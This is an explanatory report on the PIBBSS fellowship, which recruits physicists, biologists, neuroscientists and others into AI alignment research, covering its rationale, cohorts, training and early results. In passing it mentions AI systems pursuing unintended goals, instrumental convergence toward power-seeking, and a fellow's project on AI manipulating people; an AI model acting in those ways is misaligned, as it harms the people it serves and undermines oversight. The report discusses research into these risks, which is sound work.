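# PIBBSS and the movement of natural and complex-systems scientists into AI alignment research

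## What is PIBBSS, and why did it look beyond computer science?

PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) is a nonprofit that recruits researchers from physics, biology, neuroscience, philosophy and other fields to work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Nora Ammann, its first director, developed the idea in 2021 with a co-organiser who publishes as TJ. The organisation has run research fellowships since the summer of 2022. Around the turn of 2026 it renamed itself Principles of Intelligence, but the fellowship kept the old name.

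Alignment is a problem because engineers do not write the behaviour of a modern AI system line by line. They choose a measure of success, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a neural network, often billions of them, until the network scores well. A good score does not guarantee that the system will still do what its makers intended in situations unlike those in training. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) describes the danger as AI systems that "pursue goals that no one gave them" and harm people along the way.

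Much alignment work consists of testing particular models and fixing what goes wrong. PIBBSS leaned towards alignment theory, which seeks general principles of how AI systems learn, represent and pursue goals. Its founders thought that some of those principles were already known in other sciences.

### The founders' argument

Ammann and TJ started from a shortage of evidence. In 2021 the systems that alignment researchers worried about most, machines as capable as people or more so, did not exist. An engineer with doubts about a bridge can load a scale model until it breaks, and nobody could do the equivalent for a machine still to come. Researchers could reason from first principles, or they could look for something that already existed and resembled the future machine in the right respects. (In practice people who reasoned from first principles borrowed from evolution and brains anyway.)

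Brains learn, ant colonies find food and divide up labour with no ant in charge, markets produce prices that no trader planned, and populations under natural selection adapt to their surroundings without foresight. Words such as adaptation, robustness, goal-directedness and modularity apply to all of these to some degree, and to AI systems too. Biologists, neuroscientists and economists have spent decades working out what these words mean and when they apply.

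The argument for a research programme rests on two assumptions, which Ammann spelled out in 2022. The first is that people can learn how intelligent behaviour works by studying systems that already show it. The second is that some of the principles behind it hold across materials and scales, so a finding about neurons or firms might also be true of an artificial network. She did not require perfect parallels. If a principle holds for brains and colonies but fails for neural networks, researchers can still learn something about neural networks from the failure.

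The argument depends mostly on the assumption of shared principles, which is also the easier one to doubt. Ammann took a test for it from Herbert Simon, the economist and AI pioneer, who used electricity as his example. Current from a nuclear plant obeys the same equations as current from a coal plant, so an electrician wiring a house can ignore where the power comes from. On this view, an analogy between two systems is usable when both do the same job in relation to their surroundings, and when the feature of interest depends on how the parts fit together and hardly at all on what the parts are. Ammann claims that intelligent behaviour resembles electricity in this respect. She called the claim a bet, and in its January 2024 call for fellows, PIBBSS still described its work as resting on "a specific epistemic bet".

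Others have taken much the same approach. Pezzulo and Levin (2026) describe the field of Diverse Intelligence, whose members study organisms, robots and software together to understand intelligence across "substrates, scales, and origin stories". Michael Levin is a biologist at Tufts University whose research includes how groups of cells build and repair bodies. Ammann cited Levin's laboratory as proof that the approach could produce experiments as well as philosophy. Pezzulo and Levin still ask, however, how much the neural mechanisms of living things matter as a source of inspiration.

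Even if the bet is sound, someone has to transfer the concepts, and that person needs to know both the source science and alignment in detail, see which concepts match, and find where the match fails. In 2021 alignment researchers were trying to do this themselves, but most lacked the time to learn a second field properly. The scientists who had the knowledge had often never heard of alignment and had no career reason to take it up. Ammann and TJ proposed the fellowship to put a scientist and an alignment researcher on the same project and pay for the time.

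### One promising analogy and one misleading one

Biologists have long known that living things tolerate a good deal of damage, and that many mutations change nothing important. One explanation is that natural selection favoured organisms that withstand mutation. Another is that robust designs are so numerous that even a random search through possible genomes would probably find one. TJ suggested this dispute as a topic for the first fellowship because training a neural network is also a search through an enormous space, and some of the networks it finds are robust in a similar sense, in that a small change to their numerical weights leaves their behaviour unchanged. If researchers understood why, they might be able to look for training methods that make *good* behaviour robust.

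This idea seems to transfer fairly, because it concerns the shape of a search space, and it matters little whether the points in that space are genomes or lists of numbers. It is also testable. If robust networks turn up often merely because there are so many of them, a researcher who samples at random from the networks that fit the data should find plenty, even without any pressure towards robustness. However, mutation is blind, whereas the usual training methods calculate at each step which direction will improve the score, so a biologist's estimate of what blind search will find may not apply to trained networks.

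Forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive show how such borrowing goes wrong. Some forecasters estimated how much computation a human brain performs, or how much evolution used to produce one, and then asked when computers of that power would become affordable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, objected that brains and computers use computation in very different ways. Simon's test helps locate the problem. The comparison starts from what a brain and a computer can both do, regardless of their machinery. But it then counts operations, which depend on the machinery and can differ greatly between two devices that do the same job.

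The founders knew of Yudkowsky's criticism and expected some of their own projects to fail in the same way. They expected most projects to lead nowhere, but hoped that a few would make up for the rest. Their main safeguard was to let alignment researchers propose the topics. A mentor willing to spend part of a summer on an analogy presumably had some reason to think it deep, and the visiting scientist would know their own field well enough to say where the analogy failed. This arrangement seems sensible but incomplete, because both people want the project to work and neither is an expert in the other's field. In its December 2022 review of the first fellowship, PIBBSS still stressed the need to watch for disanalogies and said it was sceptical of "interdisciplinary for the sake of it".

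One part of the original case is weaker now that researchers have capable AI systems to experiment on. The organisation has adapted to this change. In a hiring post with a March 2026 deadline, Principles of Intelligence sought people to develop methods to "reverse engineer current-day systems". The argument for the natural sciences now depends less on the lack of such systems and more on whether concepts from those sciences help researchers understand experimental results.

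### The programmes and some technical terms

PIBBSS funds researchers as fellows for about three months, usually to work with a mentor from alignment research. It also pays research affiliates for an initial six months, which can be extended, to pursue their own agendas.

Much of the fellows' and affiliates' work has been on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained neural network. Researchers can read every number in such a network and still not know what the numbers do together. Their position is a little like a neuroscientist's, except that a neuroscientist can record only a small share of the brain's cells. Researchers in "mechanistic" interpretability, the more ambitious kind, try to identify the computations the network performs.

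Singular learning theory is a branch of statistics developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe. Textbook statistics usually assumes that each setting of a model's parameters gives a different behaviour. Neural networks badly violate this assumption. For example, swapping two artificial neurons in the same layer, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network does. Watanabe's theory describes how learning works when many settings are equivalent, which is close to the biologists' question about numerous robust designs. When PIBBSS first advertised for affiliates, in October 2023, it listed singular learning theory among the approaches to interpretability it had already supported.

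Computational mechanics is a theory from physics about the least information a system must keep about the past to predict the future as well as possible. If a signal alternates strictly between 0 and 1, for example, someone predicting the next symbol needs to remember only the last one. For a more complicated signal, the theory groups together all the histories that lead to the same forecast, and a good predictor needs to know only which group the signal's history belongs to. Language models learn by predicting the next piece of a text, so researchers can use the theory to guess what the models should be keeping track of internally.

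### From the first fellowship to Cape Town

The first public account of the fellowship appeared on 18 December 2021, according to GreaterWrong's *PIBBSS*, an index of forum posts about the organisation. In its announcement, PIBBSS invited evolutionary biologists, linguists, sociologists, legal theorists and specialists in statistical mechanics, among others. The first cohort had twenty fellows and worked through the summer of 2022. PIBBSS partnered with two university-linked existential-risk groups, one Swiss and one at Stanford, and with the Center for Theoretical Study at Charles University in Prague. The Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that supports work on existential risks, funded the fellowship.

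The three-month fellowship was too short for some purposes. In the December 2022 review, PIBBSS suggested a longer programme for people who could already do this kind of research independently. It advertised for affiliates in October 2023, and the first started around January 2024. By 12 January, its call for summer 2024 fellows mentioned former fellows who had become full-time affiliates.

Nora Ammann, the founding director, left six months later. On 1 July 2024 she announced in *New Executive Team & Board* that she was joining the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious research, as a technical specialist in its Safeguarded AI programme. She wrote that she had not considered leaving until the programme's head, David Dalrymple, encouraged her to apply. Lucas Teixeira and Dušan Nešić took over together. Nešić continued to run operations,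 as he had for about two years. Teixeira, who had joined a little over eight months before as research manager for the affiliates, took charge of research. Ammann joined a new board with Tan Zhi Xuan, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Ben Goldhaber and Gabriel Weil.

Funding for the fellowship continued under the new leadership. Good Ventures' *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)* lists three grants totaling $1,686,290, which Open Philanthropy recommended in April 2025 to support a summer fellowship for academics.

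At that point the organisation still used its full original name. *Research Residency, PIBBSS × Iliad*, a listing for a six-week programme in mathematical alignment research with a deadline of 2 November 2025, also uses the name PIBBSS. By early January 2026, a notice about posts and fellowships with deadlines that month used the new name, Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt), with "formerly PIBBSS" beside it. The organisation did not explain the change in that notice, but it probably came in late 2025 or the first days of 2026.

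The January notice still invited neuroscientists, evolutionary biologists, economists and political theorists to apply for the fellowship, much as the first announcement had, although the organisation's shorter name drops the biological and social systems. There is some evidence that its subject has changed too. In the job listing *Iliad Intensive + Iliad Fellowship*, Principles of Intelligence describes its purpose as building "scientific foundations within AI safety", with no mention of nature.

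The 2026 summer fellowship took place in London, and a winter fellowship was planned for Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027. In its call for applicants, PIBBSS described this as its first winter cohort and its first in the Southern Hemisphere, with places for about twenty researchers.

### Lasting employer or transit point

PIBBSS has presented itself to researchers both as a long-term home and as a route to work elsewhere. In the October 2023 advertisement, it hoped that the affiliateship would become "a serious long-term home" for promising researchers and said permanent positions were possible. But it would also count it as a success if affiliates joined other research groups, founded new ones or found independent funding. When it recruits fellows, it advertises where alumni have gone. For Cape Town, it pointed to alumni at Anthropic, Oxford, Harvard and the UK's AI Security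 Institute. In March 2026, however, Principles of Intelligence was also seeking people who wanted to "permanently work for us".

A lasting employer here means one that pays a researcher for more than a year and offers the prospect of an open-ended post. A transit point funds a researcher for a short, fixed time before they move to another employer, a university or a new organisation. A transit point can still be useful, and a scientist who leaves physics for three paid months and then finds a career in alignment may have no complaint. Someone deciding whether to give up a university post needs to know which of the two is on offer. Which was PIBBSS for the scientists who came through it?

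## Which scientists did the fellowship recruit?

Twelve of the twenty fellows in the first cohort were natural scientists, if neuroscientists are included. Exact numbers are harder to give for later years because the organisers' reviews of 2023 and 2024 have no count by field. In the table below, the rows for 2022 to 2024 are based mainly on those reviews. The later rows are based mostly on calls for applicants, so they show whom the organisation hoped to attract, not necessarily whom it recruited.

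| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Disciplines | Seniority | Place | Monthly stipend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 20 | 14 | Philosophy, physics, neuroscience, biology, economics, chemistry, computational social science | Mostly graduate level, some more junior | Remote, with an optional office in Prague | $3,000 |
| Summer 2023 | 18 | 11 | Neuroscience, dynamical systems, evolutionary theory, philosophy, law | Mostly late PhD or postdoc | Remote, then six weeks in Prague | Not in the call |
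| Summer 2024 | 12 | At least 9 | Known for only a few fellows | Higher than in 2023 | London | Not in the call |
| Summer 2025 | Perhaps 23 | Unknown | Invited: natural and social sciences, mathematics, philosophy, engineering | PhD or postdoc | Berkeley or London, undecided in January 2025 | $3,000, plus $1,000 for housing after a move |
| Summer 2026 | About 20 planned | Unknown | Invited: neuroscience, evolutionary biology, dynamical systems, economics, political theory | Not in the call | London | $4,000, plus housing support |
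| Winter 2026–27 | About 20 planned | Unknown | Invited: much the same, plus mathematics, physics, philosophy and the humanities | PhD or postdoc | Cape Town | $3,000, plus accommodation |

### Who the fellows were

In its review of the 2022 fellowship, PIBBSS gave approximate numbers by field: five fellows from philosophy, four from physics and complex systems, four from neuroscience and computational cognitive science, three from biology, two from economics, and one each from chemistry and computational social science. Philosophers were the largest single group, at 25%, and social scientists, including the economists, made up 15%. Natural scientists made up 60% if the neuroscience and cognitive science fellows are all counted among them, and 40% if none are. Some of those fellows may have been closer to psychology or computing.

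At least in its first year, PIBBSS mostly recruited researchers who were new to alignment. Six of the twenty had had almost no contact with the idea of AI risk, ten knew of it but had not followed the technical discussions, and only four had technical exposure.

Nora Ammann and Dusan Nešić reviewed the 2023 fellowship under their first names (Nora and Dusan 2024). They listed all eighteen fellows with their projects, but mentioned the previous work of only a few, such as Gabriel Weil, a law professor, and Matthew Lutz, who had studied the collective behaviour of army ants. The projects are an imperfect guide to the other fellows' backgrounds, because someone who proves theorems about rational choice might have trained in economics, mathematics or philosophy. Six fellows took ideas from the study of living things, including evolution and the brain. Three worked on law, social norms or strategies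 for governing advanced AI. The remaining nine worked on decision theory, agency, trust, the mathematics of learning or experiments with language models. Nora and Dusan wrote that most fellows' work concerned natural systems as opposed to social ones. Their list does include more projects on natural systems than on social ones, but half the projects don't fit well under either heading.

The 2024 cohort had twelve fellows, one of them part-time. In its review of that summer, PIBBSS described Matthew Clarke as coming from biomedical research and Yevgeny Liokumovich as an assistant professor at the University of Toronto, whose project was mathematical. Shaun Raviv was a journalist preparing to write about AI safety. Agustín Martinez Suñé had a doctorate in computer science, according to his testimonial on PrincInt's home page. He was a slightly surprising choice for a programme that set out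 to look beyond that field. These four fellows are too few to estimate the cohort's share of natural scientists. PIBBSS gave no reason for the smaller cohort, but funding is a plausible one, since it was short of money that summer and cancelled the closing retreat.

The size of the 2025 cohort has to be inferred. The first three cohorts total 50, which matches PIBBSS's statement, in its call for 2025 applicants, that it had funded "around 50 researchers". By early 2026, PIBBSS reported 73 alumni on its home page, which leaves 23 for 2025. That estimate is too high if the 73 include affiliates who were never fellows, and too low if they exclude fellows who did not go on to posts in government, laboratories or universities. The home page also gave about twenty as the typical cohort size.

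Even 23 is small compared with MATS, the best-known mentored training programme for AI safety researchers, which had 98 scholars and 57 mentors in summer 2025 (MATS, 2025). That is about as many researchers per mentor as in the 2023 PIBBSS cohort.

### How PIBBSS found and chose them

A neuroscientist who has never heard of alignment does not read alignment forums, so PIBBSS had to advertise elsewhere too. Its call for the first summer also appeared on Google Groups, which hosts mailing lists and discussion groups. In the version it posted on an effective altruism forum, PIBBSS invited doubtful readers to a question session with the organisers.

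PIBBSS also offered readers $500 for each person they referred who became a fellow, and $100 for each who reached the interview stage. The reader had to be the first to tell the applicant about the fellowship, or the main reason the applicant applied. The organisers said the applications they already had were about as good and as numerous as expected, but they were willing to spend more because they thought much of the programme's value depended on who the fellows were.

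In 2023, PIBBSS asked readers to spread the word and supplied announcements for them to copy (PIBBSS, 2023). It offered a referral payment again for 2025, at $300. This way of recruiting is cheap and probably works, but it depends on whom the readers know. A forum reader with friends in physics can refer physicists, but few such readers may know a legal theorist.

PIBBSS published application figures only for 2022. It received 121 applications that year, set a work task for about 60 applicants and interviewed about 40. Twenty accepted a place, roughly one applicant in six. PIBBSS had expected to take five to fifteen fellows, so it evidently found more good candidates than it had planned for.

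Applicants also needed a suitable mentor. In 2023 most mentors took one fellow and some took two. A handful of fellows worked without a mentor, but Nora and Dusan set a high bar for this. The organisers had to be excited about the idea and have good evidence that the person could pursue it independently.

For the Cape Town cohort, PIBBSS (2026) asked for a CV and a personal statement of 600 to 800 words, with samples of work optional. Applicants then had up to three rounds of interviews, in which they discussed their interests, developed a project proposal and found a mentor. They did not need a project in mind when they applied, which matters for people from other fields. A neuroscientist, for example, may know a great deal about how neurons encode movement but not know which alignment problem that could help with.

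### Why the fellows became more senior

Nora and Dusan estimated that the average fellow in 2023 had about three more years of research experience than the average fellow in 2022. They did not explain the increase, but PIBBSS had decided after the first summer that it would be less likely to accept people below graduate level, though it still thought occasional exceptions worthwhile. Fellows with little research experience had found that summer harder and would have benefited from more structure.

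The whole cohort seems to have shifted towards people who were finishing a doctorate or already had one. Turning away a few beginners can hardly account for the whole increase. Three extra years for each of eighteen fellows comes to 54 years of experience, so if PIBBSS had replaced only five beginners, each newcomer would have needed about eleven years more than the person they replaced. PIBBSS has aimed most of its later calls at PhD students and postdocs, while encouraging people with equivalent experience to apply whatever their credentials.

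Experienced researchers usually have an academic career to protect, and after the first summer PIBBSS worried that outside obligations could reduce the time fellows gave to their projects and affect which topics they chose. It also suspected that academic habits had led some fellows to wait until they had a finished paper when a quick forum post would have spread the idea sooner. It planned to be more careful about accepting people with such obligations, but most postdocs have them, so the plan conflicted with its preference for senior researchers. PIBBSS seems to have put seniority first. The 2024 fellows were again more senior on average, and PIBBSS credited this with making their research more sophisticated and complete.

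Some fellows in 2022 worked on "prosaic" alignment, which concerns AI systems built with today's machine-learning methods. Those who made good progress had mostly known some machine learning beforehand, so PIBBSS decided to give such knowledge more weight when choosing people for prosaic projects. This is reasonable, but it favours applicants who are already close to computer science. By 2024 more of the fellows were working with present-day systems, and the organisers wrote that they wanted a better balance of research directions the next year.

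### Why it attracted few legal and political theorists

PIBBSS had invited legal theorists, political economists and sociologists from the beginning. Judging by the 2022 applications, it thought it had done particularly well at attracting philosophers, physicists and brain scientists, passably with biologists and computational social scientists, and poorly with theorists of law, politics, institutions and society. It considered the poor result a missed opportunity and blamed its outreach.

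The choice of topics probably also affected who joined. Alignment researchers proposed many of the projects, and they were often interested in what makes something an agent or how goals arise in a complex system. Researchers in decision theory, information theory and cognitive science were already asking similar questions. PIBBSS observed that people from these fields could talk to alignment researchers fairly easily because they shared much of the vocabulary. About eleven of the 2022 fellows worked on foundational topics of this kind, while two worked on the ethics and social effects of machine learning. A political theorist would have found fewer projects close to their own work.

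Early recruits may then have attracted more people like themselves. One fellow from 2022 later organised a workshop on AI risk at a 2023 conference on artificial life, a field whose researchers build systems that behave like living things. Three others were writing an introduction to AI risk for physicists and biologists. The outcomes PIBBSS listed included no similar effort for lawyers. Looking back on the second cohort, Nora and Dusan said they still believed there were useful lessons in social systems, but they had "gained more traction" with people in neuroscience, dynamical systems, evolutionary theory and natural philosophy.

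Weil, a law professor in that cohort, studied how tort law, which lets people sue for harm done to them, might make AI developers pay for the risks they create. The organisers counted his move into alignment among the highlights of the summer. His success is some evidence that legal scholars were suited to the work and that PIBBSS could use them, though one case doesn't show that many others would have come.

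### The Cooperative AI track and the 2026 calls

In 2025, PIBBSS tried again to reach social scientists. With money from the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation involving AI systems, it reserved up to six places for fellows working on that topic. They could study whether AI systems are able and inclined to cooperate, what happens when many of them interact, or how cooperation changes when one party knows more than another. PIBBSS looked for specialists in game theory, behavioural economics, political science, organisational psychology and anthropology, as well as biologists who study collective behaviour. These fellows would have their own research topics but do everything else with the main cohort.

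It is unclear how many social scientists the track brought in. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers* (July 2025) names only one fellow, Aron Vallinder, who was in the 2024 cohort, before PIBBSS announced the track. He studied whether language models that play economic games with one another develop stable norms of cooperation.

The foundation also paid for a separate fellowship in Cape Town for junior researchers. AI Safety South Africa led the project in partnership with Principles of Intelligence and the University of Cape Town's AI Initiative, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*. The PIBBSS cohorts in the table don't include those fellows, but the partnership may help explain why Principles of Intelligence chose Cape Town for its own winter fellowship.

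Principles of Intelligence kept economics and political theory in its call for summer 2026. The Cape Town list was broader and included linguistics, media studies and "the humanities more broadly". Law and sociology, both on the original list, appeared in neither call, although the organisation said other fields were welcome. Mathematics was not on the original list, but PIBBSS named it in the 2025 call, along with philosophy and engineering, and again for Cape Town.

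The fellowship paid a stipend of $3,000 a month in both 2022 and 2025. For 2026, Principles of Intelligence raised it to $4,000 in London and set it at $3,000 in Cape Town, where fellows also get accommodation, weekday meals at the office and a return flight. MATS (2026), which advertised on a mailing list for researchers in discrete mathematics and algorithms, offered $5,000 a month with housing and meals for its autumn 2026 programme. But that programme lasts about ten weeks, so its stipend totals a little over $11,000, slightly less than the $12,000 PIBBSS pays for three months in London. Someone who knew of both programmes would have had little financial reason to prefer MATS.

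## How did it prepare them for alignment research?

Fellows had about three months to produce alignment research, and some had barely heard of alignment when they applied. PIBBSS gave them a few lectures but relied mainly on reading, discussion and a project of their own. Between 2022 and 2024 the organisers changed the programme considerably, mostly to bring fellows together in one place and to have them produce more finished work.

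### Reading group and opening retreat

In 2022 fellows spent six weeks in a reading group on AI risk before the twelve-week fellowship began. *PIBBSS Fellowship 2026-2027 ($3,000 stipend)* (Ogar, 2026) also lists a remote reading group before the Cape Town programme. The reading group is meant to explain why some people think capable AI systems might be dangerous, and to give fellows the vocabulary they need to talk to a mentor. Without it, a neuroscientist might easily choose a question that matters in neuroscience but has little to do with AI safety.

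PIBBSS estimated that at least 11 to 15 of the 20 fellows in 2022 gained significant exposure to AI risk and alignment. Four already had technical exposure, so those who gained it may be nearly all the fellows who had much to learn. The organisers said introducing newcomers to the subject went better than they had expected.

The 2022 fellows then met at a retreat outside Oxford. Some sessions covered the standard arguments about AI risk, such as instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals might all seek power or resources because these help with almost any goal. Introductory lectures covered information theory and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Other sessions covered how to reason about future systems from present-day stand-ins and how to tell an analogy from a disanalogy. PIBBSS fellows probably needed this last topic more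 than most newcomers to alignment do, since someone who has studied ant colonies for a decade may be too quick to compare other systems to them.

A few weeks before the fellowship ended, fellows presented their work and asked for criticism at a second retreat, near Prague. They also practised "double crux", a technique in which two people who disagree look for a claim that would change both their minds. One of these disagreements was about whether representations play a different kind of role in human thought than in the behaviour of cells.

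### Mentors

It was largely the mentor's job to tell a fellow which of several possible projects would be useful to alignment researchers, since fellows couldn't learn this from a reading list. In its call for 2025, PIBBSS said the mentor would help fellows get oriented in the field of AI risk and apply their own knowledge to it.

The amount of supervision varied. Nora and Dusan quoted one 2023 mentor who was delighted with a project that had needed "very little effort from me in terms of guidance". Another said that in most meetings the fellow reported the week's findings, while the mentor encouraged him to carry on and offered resources and contacts. These comments are stronger evidence that the fellows were capable than that the programme trained them, because people this independent might have done well with little training.

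One fellow from that year described learning what the founders had hoped such pairings would teach, concluding that methods from computational neuroscience "don't import one-to-one" into the study of artificial networks and that some might turn out to be useless there. But the fellow thought the geometry of activity across many neurons was promising to study in both fields.

Mentors were also scarce. After the first summer, PIBBSS considered replacing some of the mentors' time with help from organisers, other fellows or junior AI researchers. The few fellows who worked without a mentor in 2023 did well enough that Nora and Dusan saw working without one as a partial solution to the shortage.

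### Reports, shared offices and the symposium

In 2022 most fellows worked remotely, although they could use an office in Prague. The organisers held weekly check-ins and arranged a talk about every two weeks. In 2023 fellows worked remotely for the first half of the summer, then spent the last six weeks together in Prague, where PIBBSS provided accommodation and desks at a shared office called FixedPoint.

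That year PIBBSS also required three reports from each fellow, at the start, middle and end of the fellowship. Fellows had to set out their goal, their plan and any progress so far. They also had to explain how success would make AI safer (a "theory of change") and imagine that the project had failed and say why (a "pre-mortem"). The theory of change was probably the least familiar part for an academic. Biologists can often justify a project in their own field by pointing out that nobody knows the answer, but fellows also had to explain who would use the answer and for what.

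Nora and Dusan thought the time together greatly helped fellows' research and motivation. One fellow wrote most of a paper of over 70 pages during the six weeks in Prague. Another left with about ten actual or potential collaborators and about thirty people they would feel comfortable asking about research. The organisers chose which comments to publish, so these experiences may not be typical.

The 2023 fellowship ended with a public symposium that drew about 170 visitors. The symposium gave fellows a deadline and an audience that might include future collaborators or employers.

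In 2024 fellows spent all three months in London at LISA, an office where many other AI safety researchers work. Fellows liked the office, and one said it was better than working from home or in an office with no alignment researchers. PIBBSS also hired a programme director, Clem Von Stengel, who organised extra sessions with researchers in the area. In 2023, two people had run the fellowship, working the equivalent of about one and a half full-time jobs between them.

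However, PIBBSS also listed a need for better "cohort cohesion" in the feedback from that summer. The cancelled closing retreat may have been part of the reason, and PIBBSS admitted that it had underestimated the value of a clean ending. Fellows may also have spent less time with one another because they were surrounded by interesting people from other organisations. In its call for Cape Town, PIBBSS promises an opening and a closing retreat.

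A fellow costs much more than the stipend. In a funding request on Manifund, a website where donors fund individual projects, PIBBSS estimated that one more fellow would cost about $30,000 for three months, but cautioned that the figure might be too high. At the 2025 rate, the stipend would be $9,000 of that. The rest presumably covered housing, travel, office space, retreats and staff.

### How mentors and organisers rated the results

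PIBBSS judged that at least 6 to 10 of its 20 fellows in 2022 made interesting progress on promising research. The range is wide, and the organisers were assessing their own programme and did not say what counted as interesting.

The mentors' answers are somewhat better evidence. Ten of the fourteen filled in a survey. Eight said the fellowship was at least as good a use of their time as what they would otherwise have done, including six who said it was better. Even if all four mentors who didn't respond regretted taking part, a small majority would still have found it worthwhile. Mentors valued new perspectives on their own research, possible collaborators and concrete progress on a project. But a mentor can get all of these from a fellow who learns little about alignment, so the survey doesn't directly measure how well the fellows were trained.

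In 2024, six of eight mentors rated their projects' outcomes at 7 out of 10 or higher. Eight of nine said they were "pretty likely" or "somewhat likely" to want to mentor again, and most thought mentoring was more useful than their typical work. One described a fellow's results as "a 70th percentile paper in mech interp" (mechanistic interpretability). That would be a respectable result after three months, and the praise is more believable because it is specific.

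It is hard to say how much the design changes improved the research. Nora and Dusan were considerably more excited about the output in 2023 than in 2022, and thought the reports had helped. But the new reports, the shared office and the more experienced fellows all arrived at once, so the organisers could not separate their effects.

### Too little machine learning

Five fellows in 2022 tried to apply ideas from fields such as cognitive science, evolutionary biology and statistical mechanics to basic questions about today's AI systems. PIBBSS found this kind of project the hardest to make progress on, and mentors were less excited about these projects afterwards than about the others.

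The organisers blamed the distance between the fields. A decision theorist and an alignment researcher already use many of the same concepts. But an evolutionary biologist who wants to explain the training of a neural network must first decide what in the training corresponds to a population, to inheritance and to a mutation, and may find that nothing does. This is hard to do well without a good knowledge of machine learning, and PIBBSS acknowledged that it had not taught fellows enough of it. Besides favouring applicants who already knew some, it planned to add material on learning algorithms and interpretability, and to improve its teaching of information theory and reinforcement learning.

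Nora Ammann came to think that the fellowship needed more contact with experiments. In a September 2024 comment on *Why I funded PIBBSS*, a post by Ryan Kidd of MATS, she wrote that after two years she "wasn't entirely happy with our concrete research outputs". She had seen intriguing theoretical projects fail to produce anything tangible because the researchers had no experimental results to show whether they were making progress. One remedy was for people doing machine-learning experiments to make up roughly 10 to 15% of a cohort. Above 20%, she would worry that the programme was losing its character.

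In the same discussion, an interpretability researcher who had recently been a mentor suggested 10 to 20%. At the retreat, this mentor had seen theorists hear second-hand what happens in real experiments, while experimenters picked up ideas from the theorists. Such exchanges are an easy way to expose a philosopher to machine learning and probably improve their choice of questions, but won't teach them to run an experiment.

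Fellows' projects in 2024 involved present-day systems more often, and the feedback that year included a request for more technical support with experiments. Yet in that year's Manifund request, PIBBSS told donors that it was already addressing senior theorists' lack of engineering experience by pairing them with experienced machine-learning engineers and teaching them good habits for maintaining code. Perhaps most of this help went to the affiliates, or perhaps there was too little of it for a cohort that wanted to run more experiments. PIBBSS promised better research support for 2025.

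Principles of Intelligence was still looking for people to provide such support in spring 2026, when it advertised for an in-person technical research manager in London who knew enough machine learning and mathematics to supervise fellows. The manager would also be responsible for the Iliad Fellowship, a mentored technical alignment programme due to run in London that summer.

Iliad also offers the formal teaching that the first PIBBSS fellows lacked. According to Iliad's *Announcing* (2026), its Intensive covers learning theory, the theory of reinforcement learning and interpretability, and strong students can go on to the Iliad Fellowship. But Iliad selects applicants for excellence in mathematics, theoretical physics or theoretical computer science, so an ecologist on the PIBBSS Fellowship would probably still have to learn machine learning on the job.

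### Slow papers and missing results

In its review of the first summer, PIBBSS named several projects it was excited about, including one on how brains shape their own rewards and another on whether future AI systems could corrupt or manipulate people. It did not link to any of them, and a reader asked why.

The organisers replied that they had not meant to discuss individual projects in that post, and that much of the work was still unpublished. One team had posted its progress on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, and some fellows had submitted manuscripts to academic venues. Others wanted to develop their ideas further or check that publishing them would do no harm, and some projects had mainly informed the mentor's own research. PIBBSS had left decisions about publication to fellows and mentors. It offered to discuss a more detailed evaluation privately with people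 who assess projects.

This is a reasonable defence of any one fellow's silence, but it is less satisfactory for the cohort as a whole, because outsiders could not check the claim that 6 to 10 fellows had made interesting progress. The question came up again in the comments on PIBBSS's 2023 call for applicants, *What can we learn from biological and social systems*. The organisers answered that most fellows were still working towards publishable results. They said they would not give specifics without permission, but hoped eventually to put alumni publications on a web page.

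The academic incentives that worried PIBBSS probably contributed to the delay. A postdoc's next job may depend on papers, and hiring committees usually give little weight to forum posts. But alignment researchers do much of their arguing on forums, so a fellow who shares nothing until a paper is finished a year later misses a year of their criticism. In the discussion of Kidd's post, Von Stengel pointed to another obstacle, the lack of a venue devoted mainly to this kind of basic research.

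Most of the visibility problem went away with later cohorts. Nora and Dusan listed all 18 projects from 2023 and marked only one as having no written work. For 2024, PIBBSS linked to recorded talks by all twelve fellows except Shaun Raviv, the journalist. It also linked to written work by four of the fellows: a full paper, two forum posts and a work in progress.

Academic publication remained slower. A project that began in the 2022 fellowship appeared at CogSci, a cognitive science conference, in 2024. When Nora and Dusan wrote their review, they marked only one of the 2023 projects as published, Gabriel Weil's paper on tort law.

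### Support after the fellowship

Kidd thought PIBBSS was a better place than MATS to develop "connectors", researchers who link exploratory theory with experiments and sometimes start new lines of research. He thought they ideally need 12 to 24 months of training. He said MATS gave its scholars ten weeks, with an optional four-month extension. The PIBBSS Fellowship was only slightly longer than the basic MATS programme, and PIBBSS did not advertise a similar extension.

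PIBBSS's main way of supporting fellows after the fellowship was the affiliateship, which could be extended to twelve months or more. But when the affiliateship launched in October 2023, eighteen fellows had just finished, and PIBBSS expected to hire only about four affiliates over the following six months. Applicants from outside the fellowship could also apply. Most of the fellows would have had to rely on the contacts they had made. These could be valuable, and PIBBSS counted three to five long-term collaborations from the first summer.

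The 2024 feedback included a request for more structured support after the fellowship. PIBBSS said it would strengthen this support for 2025 but did not say how. The Cape Town fellows will have at least one reason to stay in touch after their fellowship ends in February 2027, because Ogar lists the final symposium for that spring.

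## What did their home sciences contribute to alignment research?

A scientist who moves into alignment may bring a useful idea from her old field, or she may leave its ideas behind, learn the standard methods of alignment research and apply them well. The founders of PIBBSS had bet on ideas from other fields, though a programme that only moved capable people into alignment would still have been of some use. One way to distinguish the two cases is to ask whether an alignment researcher who knew nothing of the scientist's home field might have done the same project.

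By that test, the strongest result connected with PIBBSS was a transfer of ideas. The other results are harder to classify, because several fellows took a question from their own science and answered it with ordinary machine-learning experiments.

### Belief states, an idea from physics

Adam Shai, a neuroscientist with a doctorate from Caltech who became a PIBBSS affiliate, applied computational mechanics, a theory of prediction from physics, to neural networks. He worked with Paul Riechers, who had been publishing on the theory since at least 2018. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) used the theory to predict a pattern inside a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, and then looked for it.

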